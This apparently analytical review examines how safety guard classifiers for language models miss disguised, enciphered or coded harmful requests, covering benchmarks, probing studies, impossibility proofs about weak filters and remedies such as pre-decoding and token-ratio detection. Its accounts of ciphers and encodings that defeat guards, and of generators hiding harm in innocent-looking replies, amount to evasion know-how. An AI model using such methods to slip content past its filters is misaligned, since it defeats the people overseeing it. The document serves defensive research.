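The smallest Qwen3Guard missed more harmful requests and raised false alarms more often when the requests were disguised, but its F1 score rose from 0.63 to 0.81. The score rose because harmful requests make up a much larger share of the disguised set (2,756 harmful and 3,599 harmless) than of the plain set (345 harmful and 4,234 harmless).

F1 depends on precision, which varies with the share of harmful requests in the test set. On the plain set, the guard correctly flagged about 297 harmful requests and wrongly flagged about 296 harmless ones, for a precision of 50%. On the disguised set, it correctly flagged about 2,180 and wrongly flagged about 430, for a precision of 83%. If the guard had kept the same error rates on the disguised set as on the plain one, its F1 there would have been about 0.88, so the disguise lowered its F1 by about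 0.07, to 0.81.

Miss rates don't have this problem, because both sets contain the same harmful requests. False-alarm rates are harder to compare because only 450 of the harmless plain requests also appear in disguise, and these are the difficult ones, which Oblakov and colleagues wrote to match the topics of the harmful requests. HiveTraceGuard-Pro raised false alarms on 1.6% of all the harmless plain requests, on 5.3% of those 450 in plain form, and on 13.9% of them in disguise. Roughly 4 points of the 12-point rise therefore came from the change in which requests were tested, not from the disguise.

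### A guard that caught more in disguise

Llama Guard 4 missed 38% of the harmful requests when they were in plain words but 16% when they were disguised. Disguising a message can't make its meaning clearer, so the most likely explanation is that the guard treated odd-looking text as a sign of an attack. That would also explain why its false-alarm rate rose from 7% to 24%, although part of the rise probably came from the harmless messages being harder.

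Strange spelling can't fully explain the flags, however, because Llama Guard 4 flagged 84% of the harmful disguised requests and 24% of the harmless ones. A guard that reacted only to spelling would have flagged both equally often, so Llama Guard 4 still recovered a good deal of the requests' content.

If the guard could recognise a harmful request in disguise, it could presumably read the same request in plain words, so the many plain-text requests it missed look like judgment failures or differences of policy. Oblakov and colleagues, for example, count profanity and some political content as harmful, and acknowledge that such choices reflect one operator's policy. Evidence from the guard's internal states could help to distinguish judgment failures from policy differences.

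### A small guard trained on disguised text

HiveTraceGuard-Pro has only 0.6 billion parameters but missed fewer of the disguised requests (13%) than Qwen3Guard-8B. Its developers added 38,729 disguised messages to its training data, about 8% of the total. They disguised both harmful and harmless messages so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat every disguised message as harmful.

Training on the disguises used in a test clearly helps. Five of the eight disguises in the test also appeared in the guard's training, and no other guard in the comparison was developed with this test set in mind. In a separate run by the same team, the guard missed between 8% and 14% of harmful requests in each of those five disguises. Two of the other three only changed all the letters to upper or lower case, and the guard missed 7% and 5% of those requests. The third was informal rewriting, where it missed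 31%.

Of the eight disguises, only informal rewriting changes the wording itself, so it is the closest to slang and to how people talk. The guard did much worse on it than the 13% average suggests. It may have failed because it had not been trained on such rewordings, or because they are harder to interpret. Rewording can also soften a request, so some of the misses might be reasonable.

The guard apparently learned particular substitutions rather than a general ability to reverse them. When the developers removed keyboard-layout examples from an earlier version's training data, the share of keyboard-layout requests it missed rose from 36% to 63%. Another version, trained on a keyboard substitution that differed from the test's in a few characters, missed 67.5%. After the developers matched the two substitutions and rebalanced the training data, the released guard missed 12.5%. They changed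 several things at once, so the mismatch may not account for the whole difference.

Wei and colleagues described much the same problem in generators, except that here the guard lacks both the safety training and the ability to decode.

None of six further rounds of training reduced both misses and false alarms on disguised text. One round lowered the false-alarm rate on keyboard-layout text by 4 points, to 22.2%, but misses on disguised harmful requests rose from 9.7% to 11.6%. All of these experiments used the same 0.6-billion-parameter model, so they don't show whether a larger one would have the same trade-off.

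The developers tried using a 32-billion-parameter model to teach the small guard, but rejected it because it did worse on the cases where the small guard struggled. The larger model was 50 times the size, but that didn't make up for its lack of relevant training. In a sample of these cases, it flagged 82.7% of harmless messages in the keyboard-layout disguise, compared with 25.3% for the small guard.

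### What the extra accuracy costs in time

The times in the comparison are medians for one request at a time, and they depend on more than model size. Qwen3Guard's smallest version took more than twice as long as YuFeng-XGuard's, although the two have the same number of parameters. HiveTraceGuard-Pro returns a single token and took 14.3 milliseconds, but it took 32.8 milliseconds when its developers ran it with different settings, so comparisons between different runs mean little.

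In that run, the largest Qwen3Guard took a median of 153 milliseconds, four times as long as the smallest. An operator with Uber's 100-millisecond target couldn't use it on that set-up. Its miss rate was 6 points lower than the smallest model's, whether or not the requests were disguised.

The larger version of YuFeng-XGuard took 55 milliseconds longer than the smaller one. It reduced misses by only 2 points on plain requests, but by 10 on disguised ones. An operator who tested the two versions only on plain text would have little reason to choose the larger one.

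## Evidence from inside the guard: was the message read or not?

When Xin and colleagues encrypted harmful requests, Llama Guard flagged far fewer of them. The guard may have been unable to read the encrypted requests, or it may have read them but learned to apply the "unsafe" label only to requests in plain words.

A block doesn't prove that a model read the message. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two encodings that they couldn't decode at all. The models refused almost every request, harmless or harmful.

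Comprehension and judgment failures need different fixes, so a developer has to find out which one occurred. Wang and colleagues located errors by having models write out the message they had recovered. Most guards can't do this because they return only a label, so Zhang and colleagues examined what happens inside the guard while it classifies a request.

### How a probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, its activations, from which the later layers compute the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a probe as a classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text from these numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

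$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

Here *h*₁ to *h*<sub>d</sub> are the activations of one token at one layer, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* without changing the guard. In this study, a high score *s* means that the activations resemble those of harmful requests.

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion). They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics from a public test set and encoded each one in 19 ways: 12 ciphers, two changes to the order of letters or words, and five surface disguises. A fixed sentence before each encoded request named the encoding. The published figures imply that, in plain text, Llama Guard flagged 98 of the harmful requests and 23 of the harmless ones, while WildGuard flagged 99 and 45.

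The researchers trained the probe on the plain requests and applied it unchanged to the encoded ones. A probe trained on encoded text could have used any difference between the two sets of encoded requests, even if the guard had decoded nothing. A probe trained on plain text should succeed on encoded text only if the guard represents the encoded request in a similar way to the plain one. The researchers applied the probe to two tokens at each of the 32 layers and kept the best of the 64 results. Their significance tests accounted for selecting the best result.

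They took the guard's verdict from the same run by comparing its scores for "unsafe" and "safe". At first they read the scores too early for one guard, which outputs two line breaks before its label, and got a block rate of zero even though it blocks almost everything.

Combining the probe's result with the verdict gives four outcomes:

| Probe result | Guard returned "unsafe" | Guard returned "safe" |
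|---|---|---|
| Harm represented | Blocked on content | Apparent judgment failure |
| Harm not represented | Blocked without decoding | Apparent comprehension failure |
| Probe not reliable for this encoding | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |

The "unmeasured" row is needed because a probe can miss information that is there. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a negative result rules out only a linear signal where the researchers looked.

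### From 17 and 12 encodings to 3 and 4

Zhang and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The probe appeared to work on most of the encodings under an ordinary significance test, which compares the real result with results for shuffled labels. The table shows how many encodings still passed as the researchers added controls.

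| Controls applied | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 17 | 12 |
| Length control | 6 | 7 |
| Length control and minimum score | 4 | 4 |
| All of these, with separate requests for training and testing | 3 | 4 |

The length control removed the most. Harmful requests averaged 86 characters and harmless ones 74, and the encodings preserved this difference. Sorting requests by length alone would score 0.654. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among requests of similar length. This gave the shuffled results the same advantage from length, so the probe could beat them only by using something other than length.

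A statistically significant result can still come from some other surface feature. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) addresses a related problem by giving probes tasks that they can learn only by themselves, without help from the model's representation of language. Zhang and colleagues similarly looked at encodings that the guard's base model could never decode. If the guard can't decode them either, any success by the probe must come from something other than the decoded message. They set the minimum score at the average for these encodings plus two standard deviations, which was 0.707 for Llama Guard and 0.661 for WildGuard in the final analysis.

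The last control tested whether the probe was relying on memorised requests. It had been trained on the plain versions of the same requests, so it could score well on the encoded ones by recognising a particular request. The researchers therefore trained it on half of the plain requests and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, repeating this with 200 random splits. The highest score fell from 0.985 to 0.845. The score for one of Llama Guard's encodings fell to 0.706, just below the minimum, but it ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 across the splits. Zhang and colleagues sensibly treat that encoding as unmeasured.

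The memory effect was strong on several surface disguises and almost absent on the undecodable encodings. The probe can match a disguised request to its plain version only if the two produce similar activations. So where the effect was strong, the guards probably recovered much of the text, even when the probe couldn't show that they recognised the harm.

These controls apply only to the probe. To check the verdicts, the researchers put plain requests after the sentence that names the encoding. With one surface disguise, WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain requests after that sentence but only 25 of 100 harmful requests written in the disguise. Its verdicts with that encoding were a poor indication of harm, so the researchers dropped the encoding too, which removed an apparent judgment failure on 56% of the harmful requests.

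That left three encodings for each guard. Only two of them, look-alike letters and invisible characters inserted into the text, tested disguised words, because the third only changes the word order and leaves each word readable.

### The 77% result that turned out to be false

The largest result in the first analysis came from Llama Guard and a simple substitution cipher. The probe indicated that the guard had represented the harm in 77% of the harmful requests, but the guard had blocked none of them, so it seemed to have let through requests it understood. The result passed the length control with the lowest *p*-value that 200 shuffles can produce. Zhang and colleagues initially built the study around it.

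But the guard's base model could not decode a single request in this cipher. If the guard couldn't either, the probe must have been responding to something other than decoded harm. The probe's score on this cipher was only a few thousandths above its scores on other undecodable encodings. WildGuard had three similar results (76%, 69% and 66%), also on encodings that its base model could not decode.

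False findings of this kind are largest where a guard blocks least, because the share of requests counted as "represented but passed" is roughly the share the probe marks as harmful multiplied by the share the guard passes. If the probe wrongly marks 77% of requests as harmful, the result is 77% when the guard passes everything and about 8% when it passes only a tenth. A researcher looking for guards that represent harm internally but still pass the request will therefore get the highest rates from the ciphers on which the probe is least reliable.

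Such errors were common. Llama Guard's base model could decode only seven encodings even occasionally, and WildGuard's only five. Assuming again that the guards can't decode what their base models can't, at least ten of the 17 encodings that passed the ordinary test for Llama Guard were false positives, as were at least seven of the 12 for WildGuard.

### What remained after the controls

The judgment failure that Zhang and colleagues still report occurs on text with invisible characters inserted. Llama Guard blocked 83 of the 100 harmful requests disguised this way, and WildGuard blocked 71. The probe indicated that Llama Guard had represented the harm in about 8 of the requests it passed, and WildGuard in about 7. These figures were 17 and 23 before the researchers separated the training and test requests. For look-alike letters, the final figures were only about 3 and 4, and both reached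 zero in some of the random splits.

Even the 8 and 7 are weaker evidence than they seem. Zhang and colleagues counted harm as represented if a request scored higher than 75% of the harmless requests in the same disguise, which a quarter of the harmless requests also do. If the probe couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, about 4 of the 17 harmful requests that Llama Guard passed would still have counted, as would about 7 of the 29 that WildGuard passed. WildGuard's 7 is therefore no higher than chance would give. Llama Guard's 8 is about twice as high as chance, but it varied from 2 to 16 across the splits.

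Zhang and colleagues describe both figures as lower bounds, because a probe tested on new requests misses some of the harm. That may be true, but they compare the figures with zero, and even a useless probe would have produced nonzero figures.

Across the surviving encodings, the probe found harm in 63–79% of all harmful requests. Among those with invisible characters, it found harm in only about half of the ones that Llama Guard passed and a quarter of the ones that WildGuard passed. The guards mostly blocked the requests in which the probe found harm and passed the rest. Many of these misses may therefore be comprehension failures, although the probe not finding harm is weak evidence that the guard didn't represent it.

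The study found little sign that either guard blocked text just because its form was unusual, but that result comes from a more lenient threshold and from the probe that had already been exposed to the requests.

### Ciphers and the limits of the base models

Each guard blocked at most 2 of the 100 harmful requests in each of the 12 ciphers, and almost always blocked none. In plain text, they caught almost all of the same requests. But the probe didn't pass the controls on any cipher, so it can't show whether the guards had decoded anything. The meaning could be in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or in tokens that the researchers didn't examine. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't attribute these misses either to a failure to decode the requests or to a failure to block them after decoding.

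More direct evidence comes from testing whether general-purpose models related to the guards can decode the requests. The guards' fixed prompts allow only a classification, so the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to write out the original text instead. Even with close approximations counted as successes, Llama failed on every request in 12 of the 19 encodings, and Mistral did in 14.

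Applying these results to the guards assumes that a guard can't decode what the related chat model can't. Each guard and its related chat model were trained separately from the same pretrained model. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* describes the guard as a fine-tuned version of the pretrained Llama 3.1, and *WildGuard* (2024) gives Mistral-7B-v0.3 as its starting point, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested versions trained to follow instructions. Nobody has checked whether safety training taught the guards a cipher, though it seems unlikely.

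We also have to assume that a model that can't write out a message hasn't understood it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that some models partly understand encrypted text they can't decrypt, and partial understanding might be enough to recognise harm. But a guard has to classify a message in one pass, so it might fail on encodings that a related model can decode.

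Failure to understand the text seems the best explanation for most of the misses on ciphers. The guards flagged nearly all the plain requests but almost none of the ciphered ones, and the most closely related models usually couldn't decode the text even when told to. A generator of the same size and family would probably fail to read these requests too, so the misses don't necessarily show a comprehension gap between guard and generator. The danger comes from pairing such a guard with a stronger generator, which may be able to read what the guard can't.

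Size can't explain every difference between the guards. With one surface disguise, Llama Guard blocked 85 of the 100 harmful requests and WildGuard blocked none, though the two are almost the same size. The probe didn't pass the controls for either guard, so it is unclear whether WildGuard failed to read these requests or read them but misclassified them. Both guards date from 2024 and are more than ten times the size of the smallest guards in use. The study tested only two guards on one set of English requests, so it can't show how common either failure is.

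It also doesn't cover euphemisms, slang or code words, because each of its 19 encodings can be reversed by a fixed rule. A fair test of code words would also have to include each word in its ordinary sense, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the word. Probes can be misled by how a text sounds. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A euphemism might cause the opposite error, making a probe miss a harmful request because it sounds harmless.

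### Whether the guard uses what the probe finds

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that a successful probe doesn't show that the model it examines uses the same information for its own task, because researchers train the probe separately from the model. The activations may contain traces of earlier processing that have no effect on the output.

One way to test this is to remove the information and see whether the output changes. For each list of activations *h*, researchers subtract the part that lies along the probe's weights *w*:

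$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

If a guard stopped flagging harmful requests after this change, that would be evidence that it had been using the information. If nothing changed, the result would be inconclusive because, as Barez and colleagues note, a model may hold the same information in more than one place. Zhang and colleagues propose this experiment but haven't run it, so even if the guard's internal state reliably showed that a request it passed was harmful, that would not prove a judgment failure.

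*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that chat models have one direction in their activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction made models refuse without changing their assessment of harm. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Similarly, *SafeDepth* (2026) reports that a model gave harmful answers to 62 of 200 harmful prompts even though a probe partway through the model had already identified those 62 as dangerous.

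These are judgment failures in generators, which have to be helpful as well as safe. A guard only has to produce a label, but it can still fail to use what it represents about harm. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested three guards on pairs of records of AI agents at work. The records in each pair differed only in the description of the tool the agent used, which made one action safe and the other unsafe. The scores behind the guards' verdicts ranked the unsafe record higher no more often than chance, but a reading of the guards' activations ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent hadn't used, the reading fell to about chance, so it wasn't just detecting the edit.

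The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker towards the last, where a guard produces its label. A guard can evidently contain information that its verdict doesn't reflect. But Jiao and Anderson didn't test coded text, and they fitted their method for reading the signal on other pairs of the same kind. That is an easier test than fitting a probe on plain text and applying it to coded text, because the method only has to find some consistent difference between safe and unsafe records, even if the guard doesn't represent that difference as harm.

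In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used internal activations to build better classifiers for plain text. Their classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged an F1 of 86.3, compared with 77.0 for Llama Guard 3, which has the same base. Part of that lead probably comes from training on the benchmarks' own examples, which taught the classifier how each benchmark defines harm.

The classifier built on a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 85.6, and the one built on a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 86.7. Even a very small model seems to represent most of what it needs to recognise harm in plain words. If so, a small guard's extra misses on coded text are more likely to come from failing to decode the text than from misjudging its harm.

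Some misses may not fit neatly into either category. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested chat models on harmful requests written in a different script from the usual one. The models could recover the meaning when told to, but often failed to act on it when given only the request. When they were made to decode the request before responding, they refused again wherever the decoding was accurate. A guard without this decoding step could miss a message that its base model is able to decode, and neither more knowledge of the code nor better judgment of harm would necessarily fix this.

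## What proofs about weak filters establish

A test showing that one guard misses a cipher leaves open whether a better guard would catch it. A proof can cover every guard of a certain kind, including ones nobody has built. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves such a result for guards that do much less computation than the generator they protect. The paper calls guards "filters".

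### The theorem

Ball and colleagues proved that, for any source of varied, harmless prompts, someone could build a generator and a program that writes prompts to draw harmful answers from it. Their proof shows that no filter that runs much faster than this generator could reliably tell those prompts from the harmless ones.

In the formal version, an ordinary generator *M* takes time *t* to produce each token. There is a modified generator *M*′, somewhat slower than *M*, and a program that disguises harmful prompts. *M*′ answers a disguised prompt almost exactly as *M* would answer the plain one, and on harmless prompts it nearly always behaves like *M*. For some constant ε between 0 and 1, a filter that runs in time o(*t*<sup>ε</sup>) has almost no ability to distinguish the disguised prompts from the harmless ones. The notation means that the filter's running time becomes negligible compared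 with *t*<sup>ε</sup> as *t* grows.

If δ is the small advantage that such a filter can still have, then on these disguised prompts

$$\text{miss rate} \ge 1 - \text{false-alarm rate} - \delta$$

A filter that flags 1% of the harmless prompts will therefore flag only about 1% of the disguised ones. It can catch more of them only by blocking more harmless prompts.

Ball and colleagues don't give a value for ε, which makes the theorem hard to apply to a real guard. Suppose a generator takes a trillion steps (*t*) per token. If ε is 0.5, *t*<sup>ε</sup> is a million steps, and if ε is 0.9, it is about 63 billion. A guard that takes 1% as many steps as the generator would take 10 billion, which is far above the first figure and below the second. This comparison is only illustrative, because the theorem concerns how running times grow and ignores constant factors.

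### A puzzle that takes time to solve

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) compares one to a box that nobody can open until a set time has passed. The puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a fixed number of steps, done one after another.

Ball and colleagues use a puzzle that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996:

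$$f(n,r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

The solver squares *r*, keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, and repeats this *t* times. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors don't help. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut, because only the maker knows the two primes whose product is *n*. If *n* were 55, or 5 × 11, the maker could replace the exponent, 2ᵗ, with its remainder after division by 4 × 10, which is below 40 even for a million squarings. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody is known to be able to recover them from *n* in a reasonable time.

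In the proof, only the generator has time to find the solution that unlocks the harmful request. Ball and colleagues also make the disguised prompt look like an ordinary one, so a filter can't catch it by blocking anything odd, which some real guards seem to do.

Ball and colleagues assume that repeated squaring has no general shortcut. Decades of experience in cryptography support this assumption, but nobody has proved it, so their theorem is conditional. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break puzzles based on repeated squaring. Cryptographers have built other puzzles that may resist quantum computers, but the 2025 paper leaves open whether its proof works with them.

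### Secret keys, rewritten prompts and replies

Ball and colleagues also proved results for stronger filters under different conditions. In the table, "polynomial time" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the security level. Theorists commonly use this as a standard for feasible computation.

| What the filter does | Time the filter may take | What the proof requires |
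|---|---|---|
| Checks prompts | Much less than the generator | Time-lock puzzles |
| Checks prompts | Any polynomial time | The attacker and the generator share a secret key |
| Checks prompts | Any polynomial time | The generator has a public key and a matching private one |
| Rewrites or rejects prompts | Any polynomial time | A shared secret key and a hidden mark that survives the rewriting |
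| Checks replies | More than the generator, within limits | Time-lock puzzles and harm that is hard to recognise |

The result on rewriting depends on watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a text. If the filter can reword a prompt thoroughly enough to destroy the watermark, the proof doesn't apply. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that no known watermark provably survives every kind of edit.

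The result on replies is compatible with the tests in which guards caught many harmful answers to encrypted requests, because it concerns a different kind of reply. Ball and colleagues note that a filter on replies is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. They therefore measure harm with an imaginary judge that neither the generator nor the filter can consult, and that can compute for far longer than either. The specially built generator writes an innocent-looking reply, with harmful content hidden in a puzzle that only the judge can solve.

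Ball, Gluch and colleagues give the everyday example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The conference version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), states more directly that filters on replies fail when they are computationally weaker than whoever uses the reply. A harmful answer in plain English doesn't meet that condition, because the reader needs no extra computation to use it. The theorem is more relevant when the generator replies in code.

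### How far the theorem reaches

Quanta Magazine's headline is broader than the theorem. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Greg Gluch, a coauthor of the paper, explains that the theorem doesn't show that an arbitrary deployed model is already vulnerable. The vulnerable generator is a new one, built around an existing model to look for hidden puzzles and act on what it finds. It needn't be a neural network, since the paper defines a language model as any algorithm that assigns probabilities to the next token.

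Ball and colleagues concede that this generator is contrived, but they reasonably defend using it. An outside body, such as a regulator, may have to filter a model without access to its internal workings. If it promises a filter that works for any model, a single counterexample refutes the promise. The theorem doesn't refute the narrower promise an operator makes when protecting one known model.

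They also argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Finally, they note that some language models behave differently in training and in use. This makes hidden modes of behaviour more plausible, but it falls well short of showing that a model would solve secret puzzles in its prompts.

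In the 2026 version, Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires resources comparable to the generator's, along with access to its internals. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which rules out filters below *t*<sup>ε</sup> but leaves open what a filter between *t*<sup>ε</sup> and *t* could do. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that matching the generator's resources would be enough, and Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that adversarial prompts might still fool such a filter.

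The limit also applies to running time, not to the number of parameters. Ball and colleagues cite the small size of guards such as Llama Guard 4 as evidence that the imbalance is realistic, but size is only a rough guide to running time. Marinov and Fitzgerald explain that a time-lock puzzle limits sequential steps, not total work. Widening a model's layers adds few sequential steps because the new parameters mostly work in parallel, while writing out reasoning adds many because each token depends on the ones before it. A small guard that reasons at length could therefore take more sequential steps than a large guard that returns one token.

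The theorem doesn't show how often harmful messages get through in practice, either, because the proof doesn't establish what share of them use the disguise it describes. If that share were one in 1,000, missing every disguised message would add at most 0.1 percentage points to a guard's overall miss rate.

A different kind of proof has the same limitation. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that, for a generator that can produce any finite text, a guard can enforce a policy without errors only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the policy. No such algorithm exists for some policies, such as a ban on every program that would ever perform a harmful action. More computing time doesn't help with these policies, whereas Ball and colleagues' result covers cases in which a perfect filter exists but would be too slow.

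Amer and colleagues show that a guard's average error can be tiny even when some errors are provably inevitable. Suppose a finite list covers 99.9% of what a generator produces in practice. A guard that passes the harmless texts on the list and blocks everything else would let no harmful text through and would wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of texts. Someone would first have to classify every text on the list correctly, and no single algorithm can do that for every list.

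Ball and colleagues added small experiments to the 2026 version to show that the problem occurs in practice. They tested two guards on 1,097 jailbreak prompts, first as written and then in five encodings. Llama Guard 2, with 8 billion parameters, missed 34% of the original prompts and 66–88% of the encoded ones. ShieldGemma, with 2 billion, missed 79% of the originals and 78–92% of the encoded ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, later work defeated four production systems and fourteen open-weight guards with prompts designed to be unreadable to a weaker filter.

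These results make the concern credible, but the experiments with the two guards don't test the theorem's time limit, because a short program could reverse any of the five encodings almost instantly. The guards more likely failed because they had never learned to decode the encodings, or couldn't decode them while producing only a label.

### Too little computation or too little knowledge

A cipher can defeat a guard that has all the information needed to decode it. Even if the prompt names the rule, the guard still has to apply it, and a long enough procedure will take more steps than the guard can run. More computation or a separate decoding program could solve this problem.

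Decoding a familiar code word takes almost no computation, but a guard that hasn't learned the word's meaning can't infer it from a message that gives no clues, however long it runs. The main theorem doesn't cover this failure because it assumes a limit on the guard's running time, not on its knowledge.

The closest formal counterpart to coded language is the result on secret keys, where a filter with far more time than the generator still fails because it lacks the key that the sender and receiver share. But cryptographers design keys so that using them reveals nothing. People use slang in sentences, repeat it and explain it to newcomers, so a guard or its developers may be able to work out what it means.

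Model size matters more for knowledge than it does in the theorem. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites work that puts the figure at 2 to 4. At 2 bits per parameter, a guard with 0.6 billion parameters could store 1.2 billion bits. If each code word and its meaning took a generous 1,000 bits, 10,000 of them would fill less than 1% of that capacity.

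A small guard therefore has room for a large dictionary of codes, though the same space must also hold everything else it learns. The harder problem is that it may not see a rare code word often enough to learn it. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024), models could hardly memorise facts accurately with fewer than about 35 passes through the training data. General pretraining usually makes only one pass, so a large model could also fail to learn a new or obscure code word.

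### Who has to understand the message

People who write algospeak for a large platform usually want many others to understand it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* describes this as the reverse of classical cryptography, since the writer wants people to be able to read a message that a machine can't. This limits how far the writer can disguise the message, because few people would solve a long cipher to read a comment and nobody could solve a time-lock puzzle in their head.

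A mass audience can learn a new code word only if others explain it or use it in contexts that reveal its meaning, and a guard's developers can collect the same evidence. They may be able to use it to keep the guard current, although the guard may miss a new word until they update it. This argument is plausible but largely untested on human audiences.

Only the generator has to decode a request sent to it, so the writer can use a code that no person would have the patience to read. As generators improve, they can decode more of these codes, but a guard that has to answer quickly may not keep up.

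One objection to the audience argument is that harm doesn't always need a large audience. Two people can agree in private that an innocent word means something criminal, and a guard that receives only their later messages may have no way to tell. Larger groups with shared references can also keep using more heavily disguised language, but Fillies, Robertson and Hancock point out that a more structured code takes time to develop and teach to an audience, and makes it harder for outsiders to join in.

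That drawback matters to a group that wants to recruit or a dealer who needs strangers to recognise an offer, but much less to a closed group that already knows the code. The audience argument is therefore strongest for public posts meant to spread and weakest for private messages.

Private code words are less useful against a generator because it has no access to what two friends have agreed. The writer has to explain the word or provide enough context, and a guard that receives the whole conversation gets the same information. With a cipher, the same explanation may help only the generator, because the guard may be unable to carry out the steps. So missing knowledge is likely to be the main problem for guards that screen posts between people, while guards in front of a generator also have to handle codes that require more computation than they can do.

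## Trials of remedies and what each leaves open

A remedy that helps a guard with long ciphers may do nothing for new code words. Several simple measures have only partly worked. Warning a model about disguise barely changed its decisions, while taxonomy prompts and training on a community's posts helped unevenly. Training on disguised examples worked best for the disguises it included. Checking replies works less well when the generator also answers in code. Developers have therefore tried changing the system around the guard.

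### Decoding the message first

If a guard can't read a code, another program can decode the message before the guard receives it. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built such a system with Transurban, a toll-road company that wanted to protect its chatbot without sending customers' messages to an outside moderation service.

The software first checks whether a message is in a common computer encoding and, if so, decodes it. Otherwise it identifies the language and translates the message into English if it is in one particular language that guards handle badly. If neither applies, it tries every key of a simple substitution cipher until the result looks like English. The message then goes to Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters. The team had also fine-tuned this guard on attacks, training about 4 million added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

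The test of DecipherGuard applied ten attacks to each of 1,879 harmful requests. Three attacks encoded or translated the request, and the other seven put it in a role-play, programming task or similar frame. The ordinary Llama Guard flagged 81.64% of the plain requests and 57.48% of the attack prompts. The rate for OpenAI's moderation service fell further, from 76.64% to 39.19%. The table shows what each part of DecipherGuard added on the 80% of attack prompts kept for testing.

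| System | Attack prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.65% |
| With decoding only | 76.23% |
| With fine-tuning only | 92.31% |
| With both | 94.05% |

Decoding alone added 18.6 points. If all of that gain came from the three attacks that decoding can reverse, Llama Guard went from flagging about 13% of those requests to about 75%, close to its result on plain requests. The guard hadn't changed, so most of its earlier misses on these codes must have been comprehension failures.

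Fine-tuning alone did even better. The published figures imply that the fine-tuned guard flagged about 81% of the encoded and translated requests without any decoding. But every training example was an attack labeled "unsafe", so the guard could have learned to treat the code itself as a sign of harm.

The false-alarm test wouldn't reveal this because all 2,000 of its harmless prompts were in plain English. DecipherGuard flagged 1.12% of them, compared with 0.13% for Llama Guard. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless encoded or foreign-language messages could trigger the decoder and that they haven't measured how often this causes a false alarm.

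They also tested only encodings that the system had been built for. All ten attacks appeared in both the training and the test data, as did the same underlying requests, under different attacks. Text in an unfamiliar cipher would reach the guard undecoded, and the outcome would depend on how the guard classifies strange text. Developers can add a decoder for each cipher they learn about, but decoders don't help with code words, because a message containing a euphemism is already in English and passes through unchanged.

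Fine-tuning took 58 minutes on two consumer graphics cards, but the team didn't measure how much time decoding adds to each message. The prototype also sent text to an outside translation service, which a company in Transurban's position would have to replace.

### Flagging text that splits into too many tokens

A filter can use less compute by looking for signs of encoding without trying to decode the text. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), from the software company JFrog, does this by measuring how a tokenizer splits the text. A tokenizer gives frequent strings of letters their own tokens, so a common word often takes just one. Encoded text contains few frequent strings, so it splits into many short pieces. The filter divides the number of characters by the number of tokens and flags the text if the result is too low.

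The example is a 613-character passage from a speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the original into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple cipher, the passage is the same length but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The best threshold for this tokenizer was 2.92 characters per token, so the filter passes the original and flags the enciphered version.

The researchers tested the filter with four tokenizers on about 20,000 English prompts, both as written and in five disguises. It distinguished ordinary prompts from each kind of disguised prompt with 99.1% to 99.8% accuracy. They chose the thresholds using these same prompts, so the filter would probably do slightly worse on new text. Running it takes almost no extra computation because the text has to be split into tokens for the generator anyway.

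Even with this accuracy, most of the filter's flags could be false alarms where encoded text is rare. The figures for GPT-4o's tokenizer imply that about 0.8% of the ordinary prompts fell below the threshold. If one prompt in 10,000 were encoded, the filter would flag about 80 ordinary prompts for every encoded one.

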